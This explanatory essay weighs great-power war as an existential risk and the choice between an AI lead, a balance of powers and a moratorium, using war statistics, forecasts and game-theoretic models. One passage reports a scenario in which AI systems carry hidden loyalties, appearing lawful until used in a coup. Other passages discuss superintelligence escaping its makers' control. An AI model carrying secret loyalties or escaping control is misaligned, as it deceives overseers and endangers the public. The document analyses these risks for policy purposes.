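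*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) divides the danger into three pathways: tension makes other risks worse, war causes a catastrophe directly, or war combines with another risk. The first can happen without any fighting, as when Cold War tension drove the nuclear arms race. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine had damaged relations with the West, the Russian delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

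*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI can also be a risk factor by making nuclear war more likely. AI could therefore contribute to extinction even if no AI ever escaped human control.

### How often do great powers fight?

Great powers have fought one another about twice a century over the past 500 years. If the chance of such a war is 2 per cent every year, the chance of at least one between now and 2050 is about 38 per cent, and over 80 years it is 80 per cent.

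Many scholars think the chance of war between great powers has fallen since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence, including such wars, have declined. Supporters of this view credit nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Democracies have almost never fought one another, but the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy, so that can't explain why it and the United States never fought a direct war. China and Russia aren't democracies today either.

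The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no clear downward trend since the early nineteenth century in how readily states use force against each other. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) pointed out that very large wars are so rare that several decades without one prove little. If the yearly risk of a war between great powers were a constant 2 per cent, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance of going 77 years without one.

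Braumoeller's data could miss a real decline in war around the world. They begin in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars, and leave out most states outside Europe in the early decades, when Europe was unusually peaceful.

The long peace should still shift our beliefs somewhat. Suppose we start with 65 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is still 2 per cent, and 35 per cent confidence that it has fallen to 0.4 per cent. The chance of 77 peaceful years is 21 per cent at the higher rate and 73 per cent at the lower one. After 77 such years, our confidence should be 35 per cent in the higher rate and 65 per cent in the lower. The chance of war over the next 77 years is then 45 per cent, which is the result Clare reached by adjusting the historical rate in this way.

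Clare's estimate for the nearer future is higher than that average suggests. He gives about a one-in-three chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050, partly because tension between the great powers has risen and AI could upset the balance between them.

### How large could a war become?

Most wars stay small. In the data Clare uses, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average was 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. The Second World War killed almost 17 million people in battle and about 66 million altogether.

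Several researchers have described this pattern with a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α makes huge wars more common. If α is 1.5, wars with at least 10 million battle deaths are about a third as frequent as wars with at least 1 million, and the same ratio holds for each further tenfold increase.

Using such a model, Braumoeller estimated that any given war has at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If 50 wars break out over the next century, the chance that one of them causes extinction is about 1.5 per cent.

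That estimate comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. According to *How bad could a war get?*, published values of α run from 1.35 to 1.74. If a war has already killed as many soldiers as the Second World War did, its chance of going on to kill 8 billion people is about 12 per cent with the lowest α and about 1 per cent with the highest. Other kinds of curve, some of which make huge wars much rarer, fit the same data equally well.

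The model also leaves out how people would react. Armies could hardly keep fighting after 90 per cent of humanity had died, and leaders would have every reason to stop long before then. But the model could also underestimate the risk, because it counts only soldiers who die in battle, and wars fought with cannons and horses are a poor guide to engineered diseases. Clare considers 1.5 per cent too high and puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century between 0.025 and 1 per cent. To get the lower figure, he assumed 0.005 per cent for each of five sources: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons nobody has invented yet.

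### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of short-term predictions), shared their arguments and could then revise their forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

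| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of two, but their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of more than seven. Much of the disagreement was about nuclear winter.

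These forecasters thought nuclear weapons accounted for only a small part of the danger. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts of 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters for extinction from all causes by 2100. All of these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, so for AI they are now mainly of historical interest.

Newer forecasts cover the risk of war better than the risk of extinction. About 3,300 people have contributed to *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and in September 2026 they put the chance of such a war, defined as one that kills more than 10 million people, at 22 per cent. The forecast was 20 per cent in March 2023, so it has hardly changed during three years of rapid progress in AI. Another Metaculus question, Stevens' *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021), had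 a forecast of 10 per cent in October 2025.

A smaller Metaculus group gave a 10 per cent chance in answer to *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* That is about 2 per cent a year, twice the yearly risk implied by the forecast for 2050. But only 37 people had taken part by December 2024, so this is weak evidence that AGI would make war more likely.

Experts in foreign policy seem more worried. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 of them on behalf of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. More than 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years, and 22 per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon. These figures are the shares of respondents who expected each event, not the probability that it will happen. If every respondent put the chance of a world war at 40 per cent, the share expecting one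 would be zero.

### Multiplying the links

The chance of extinction through the nuclear route is the chance of a great-power war, times the chance that the war becomes a nuclear catastrophe, times the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. The middle values below are only illustrative.

A 30 per cent chance of war by 2050 is slightly below Clare's estimate. A 10 per cent chance of escalation then gives a 3 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe, which lies between the tournament's two medians. The chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone is much harder to estimate. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who co-wrote a well-known 2007 study of nuclear winter, thought that even 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Dividing the nuclear experts' two medians for 2100 gives about 7 per cent. The middle value of 0.1 per cent is roughly halfway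 between these extremes on a logarithmic scale.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Chance of extinction if only this link changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war by 2050 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, given war | 3% | 10% | 30% | 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Extinction, given catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.1% | 7% | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 480 |

With all three links at their middle values, the chance is 0.003 per cent, or about 1 in 33,000. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was about three times as high, and the nuclear experts' was 40 times as high. The chance ranges from 1 in 33 million with every link at its low value to about 1 in 95 with every link at its high value.

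Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills everyone. Moving that chance from the lowest to the highest value in its range multiplies the final estimate by 7,000, compared with 10 for the chance of escalation and 5 for the chance of war. Better research on soot, farming and survival would therefore narrow the estimate far more than better forecasts of war.

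The high values may also occur together. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's AI would have more reason both to start a war and to use nuclear weapons in it. A war over AI could therefore be more likely to escalate than one over a disputed border.

The calculation leaves out disease and loss of control, which could easily outweigh everything in it. If a great-power war raised the chance of extinction from those causes by one percentage point, a 30 per cent chance of war would add 0.3 percentage points to the total risk, or 100 times the middle estimate for the nuclear route. An increase of a tenth of a point would still add ten times that estimate. Nobody has measured this effect, and there is no historical case from which to estimate it.

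## Is it safer to seek a lead, a balance or a halt?

If each side could check that the others had stopped, a halt to developing superintelligence would probably be safer than a bid for dominance or an endless race, but no great powers have agreed to one. By early December 2026, the United States and China had begun talks about AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had promised to limit what it builds.

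If governments keep dangerous AI models and chips out of other hands, fewer states and groups can cause a catastrophe, but the leading state becomes relatively stronger. American chip controls, for example, may delay a reckless project in China, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep their country weak. If governments let AI spread, rivals have less reason to fear the leading state, but the risk of terrorism rises for everyone.

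### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The American government also wants a lead. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A leader can also do more safety work without falling behind.

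The main objection is that a better model doesn't bring domination by itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual gains. The present lead of a few months is too short for that, though it gives software companies time to fix flaws.

A modest lead is therefore easier to defend than a bid for dominance, but rivals may not believe that the leader will stop there. A Chinese official who reads that democracies should seek military superiority has little reason to think they only want more secure software. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States could stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. A commission that advises Congress on China wanted to go further and, in November 2024, recommended a programme like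 the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

### Would a dominant power end war?

A dominant power could prevent wars between states by disarming everyone else, but people also fight wars within states. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, fought within the Chinese empire, killed at least 20 million people. An army of obedient machines might make rebellion hopeless, which would prevent civil wars but also remove one of the last checks on a tyrant.

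Dictatorships have usually had rivals that could outlast them. Nazi Germany fell because other great powers defeated it, and millions of people escaped from communist countries to freer ones. A world dictatorship would have no foreign enemies and no border to escape across. If it also controlled superintelligence, it might last far longer than any dictatorship in history.

The danger could come from inside a democracy that had won the race. Katzke and Futerman point out that a company, a project leader or part of the security services might control the winning system, and would then have the same lead over its own government that the country had over its rivals. A race makes this more likely because it encourages secrecy and leaves little time for public debate.

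In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups normally need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for instance, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government but failed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could replace such troops, and the officials who might otherwise resign or leak the plan. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they seemed to obey the law until the day of the coup. To reduce these risks, several independent groups could inspect the systems, and no official or company would have sole use of the strongest ones.

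The leading state could also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is most likely if superintelligence would bring dominance. To defeat every army and every other AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave its makers little time to develop ways to control it. By the time the state was dominant and could slow down, it would already have built the dangerous system.

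Dominance might therefore end great-power war but create dangers that nobody outside the dominant power could correct. The trade-off would be better if the winner were certain to be democratic, careful and in control of its AI, but nobody can guarantee that before the race is over.

### The case for a balance

Several strong powers can prevent one another from becoming a world dictatorship. If one government makes a terrible mistake with AI, others survive to learn from it. A balance also suits middle powers, which would rather choose between suppliers than depend on one.

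The main danger is that the race never ends. Each power has to match every advance, including those it would rather have tested for longer. If each new generation of AI carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster because everyone was hurrying, the total risk over ten generations would be 18 per cent.

But a balance can make limits possible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty restricting missile defences in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear missiles. In 1990, they agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would be tempted to attack. A similar agreement today could forbid the use of AI to hunt missile submarines. A country that expected to win the AI race would have less reason to sign.

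### The Manhattan Trap

Some people want to stop the race before anyone reaches superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call. In the group's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

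Critics reply that the country that stops will lose. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced plans for superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment.

Katzke and Futerman answer that the assumptions used to justify the race also imply that it is self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any army, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are right, China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and might go to war to stop it.

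The United States could avoid that danger in three ways, none of them attractive. Chinese leaders might fail to understand superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would probably need huge data centres, which would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side had time for safety.

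Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the United States gains little by racing. If they can't, China has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

To win, a state would have to avoid war, keep control of its AI and prevent a seizure of power at home. If it had an 80 per cent chance of doing each, its chance of doing all three would be only about 50 per cent.

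This argument works best against people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden dominance. A government that expects AI to strengthen its economy gradually can keep competing without contradicting itself. Even a government that accepts the whole argument may race if it doesn't trust its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, but it would wait if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

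They call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

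### When would a moratorium pay?

The trust dilemma depends on how bad governments think a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium would be in each state's interest. Two of its seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, but anyone can check the mathematics.

The model has two states, and each either races or pauses. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A state that pauses is slower and perfectly safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. A state's expected payoff is:

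P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The chance that a state's superintelligence would be safe is s, and the same chance for its rival is r. Each is 0.85 if the state in question races and 1 if it pauses. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

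This table gives the payoffs to one of two equal states when the winner takes everything.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up worse off than if both had paused. When C is 3, the states face a trust dilemma. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races.

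If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing. The two are equal when C is about 1.6, which is the first threshold, so a moratorium can hold only if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. By a similar calculation, a state will pause even if its rival races once C passes 8.9.

A gap between the states changes these thresholds. The next table applies the paper's formulas to three sizes of gap.

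| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A small lead is in one way worse than a tie, because the follower has more to gain by gambling and the leader is not far enough ahead to stop alone. A large lead lets the leader pause safely, though a follower that isn't very worried will keep racing. A large lead also makes trust less important, because the follower knows the leader will pause. Nobody can say which of these cases fits the United States and China, since the gap in the model can't be converted into months.

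A halt is easier to agree on when losing the race is less bad. If W is 0.7, so that a safe loss is worth 0.3, the first threshold for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has nearly the same effect. Secure nuclear weapons and quick copying also make a halt easier to agree on, because both reduce what the winner gains. But if racing is only 5 per cent likely to end in disaster, the threshold rises to 2.9 and a halt becomes harder to agree on.

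A moratorium also needs leaders who think extinction is much worse than defeat by a rival. Katzke and Futerman's example treats Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. In the model with W at 1, this makes C equal to 0, and two equal states would race.

The model may make a halt look more attractive than it is. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely, so the pause is a slower and safer race. Under a permanent ban, neither state would get it, and a government that valued the present situation less than an even chance of winning would be harder to persuade to accept one. The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more would make a moratorium harder. On the other hand, the model leaves out war and sabotage, which would make racing less attractive.

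They argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control. Over 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park later that year. But C measures the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning, and more powerful AI makes both look larger, so leaders can become more frightened without becoming more willing to stop.

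### When governments disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs for later work, but their formulas show what could happen when beliefs differ. In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states, if the United States puts C at 3 and China puts it at 1, China races whatever the United States does and the United States races in response, so one government that isn't worried is enough to prevent a moratorium.

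If the United States sets C at 10 instead, it pauses alone. The total risk of disaster then falls only slightly, from 15 to 12 per cent, because China wins 82 per cent of the time and 15 per cent of its victories end in disaster. The American chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

Disagreement does less harm if both governments are at least moderately worried. Suppose the United States puts C at 10 and China puts it at 3. The United States will pause in any case, and China does better by pausing too if it knows how worried the United States is. If it doesn't know, it should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that the United States will.

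A government can't expect its rival to believe its warnings about the dangers of superintelligence. With C at 1, China gains if it frightens the United States into pausing while China continues, and American leaders know that. Published experiments that scientists in both countries can repeat would be more convincing than official warnings.

### Checking an agreement

Imperfect inspections can still create enough trust. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that the United States is cheating, and inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of finding a secret project if one exists. If they find nothing, the chance that the United States is keeping its promise rises to 71 per cent, above the 48 per cent in the last example. But if China starts by putting that chance at 20 per cent, a clean inspection raises it to only 38 per cent, which is too low.

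Inspections can also reveal too much. In a 2020 paper that Katzke and Futerman cite, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection that shows whether a country is cheating may also show an enemy what to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

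AI in general fails both tests, since the same model can write advertisements and plan air raids. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would pass both as long as nobody had built it yet. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and a country could keep these separate from its army's computers. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

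This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and a company might do that research in the same data centers it uses to serve customers. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were used for as well as where they were. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

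Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in an earlier model that teams may take more risks when they know too much about one another's progress. That is another reason for inspectors to report only whether a country has broken its promise.

An agreement must also survive cheating. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of a new race to be enough to deter cheating in most cases. If it weren't, the states still in the agreement would face the same problems as with any threat of sabotage.

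### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe have also discussed an "AI cartel", in which leading powers would cooperate to keep the most advanced AI from spreading. This could ease the dilemma between spread and dominance, because if the United States and China restricted AI together, fewer countries and groups would have dangerous systems and neither power would fall behind the other.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. Many of the countries left out resented this. China and France, which already had the bomb, didn't join until 1992, and India never has.

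An AI cartel would be harder to maintain than a nuclear one because copying a model is much easier than making a bomb. China would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models, even though publishing them has won the companies users around the world. American companies would have to accept limits too, and middle powers would have more reason to build their own AI. A cartel that limited only outsiders would leave its members free to race each other.

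### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and warn each other. In September 2026, they held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), quoting China's commerce ministry. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Urgent* (2026) that the countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

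Trump was less enthusiastic about restrictions, saying during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts these public statements with the private talks. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them.

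Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than their countries' 2024 declaration, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which could cover far fewer cases. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention a military agreement.

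None of these reports describes a limit on training more powerful AI, or inspections of data centres. Bessent said competition would continue, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. The incident channel could help if a criminal group's attack looked like the work of the other government. It would help much less if one government feared the other was about to pull ahead, because neither would have a duty to report a breakthrough.
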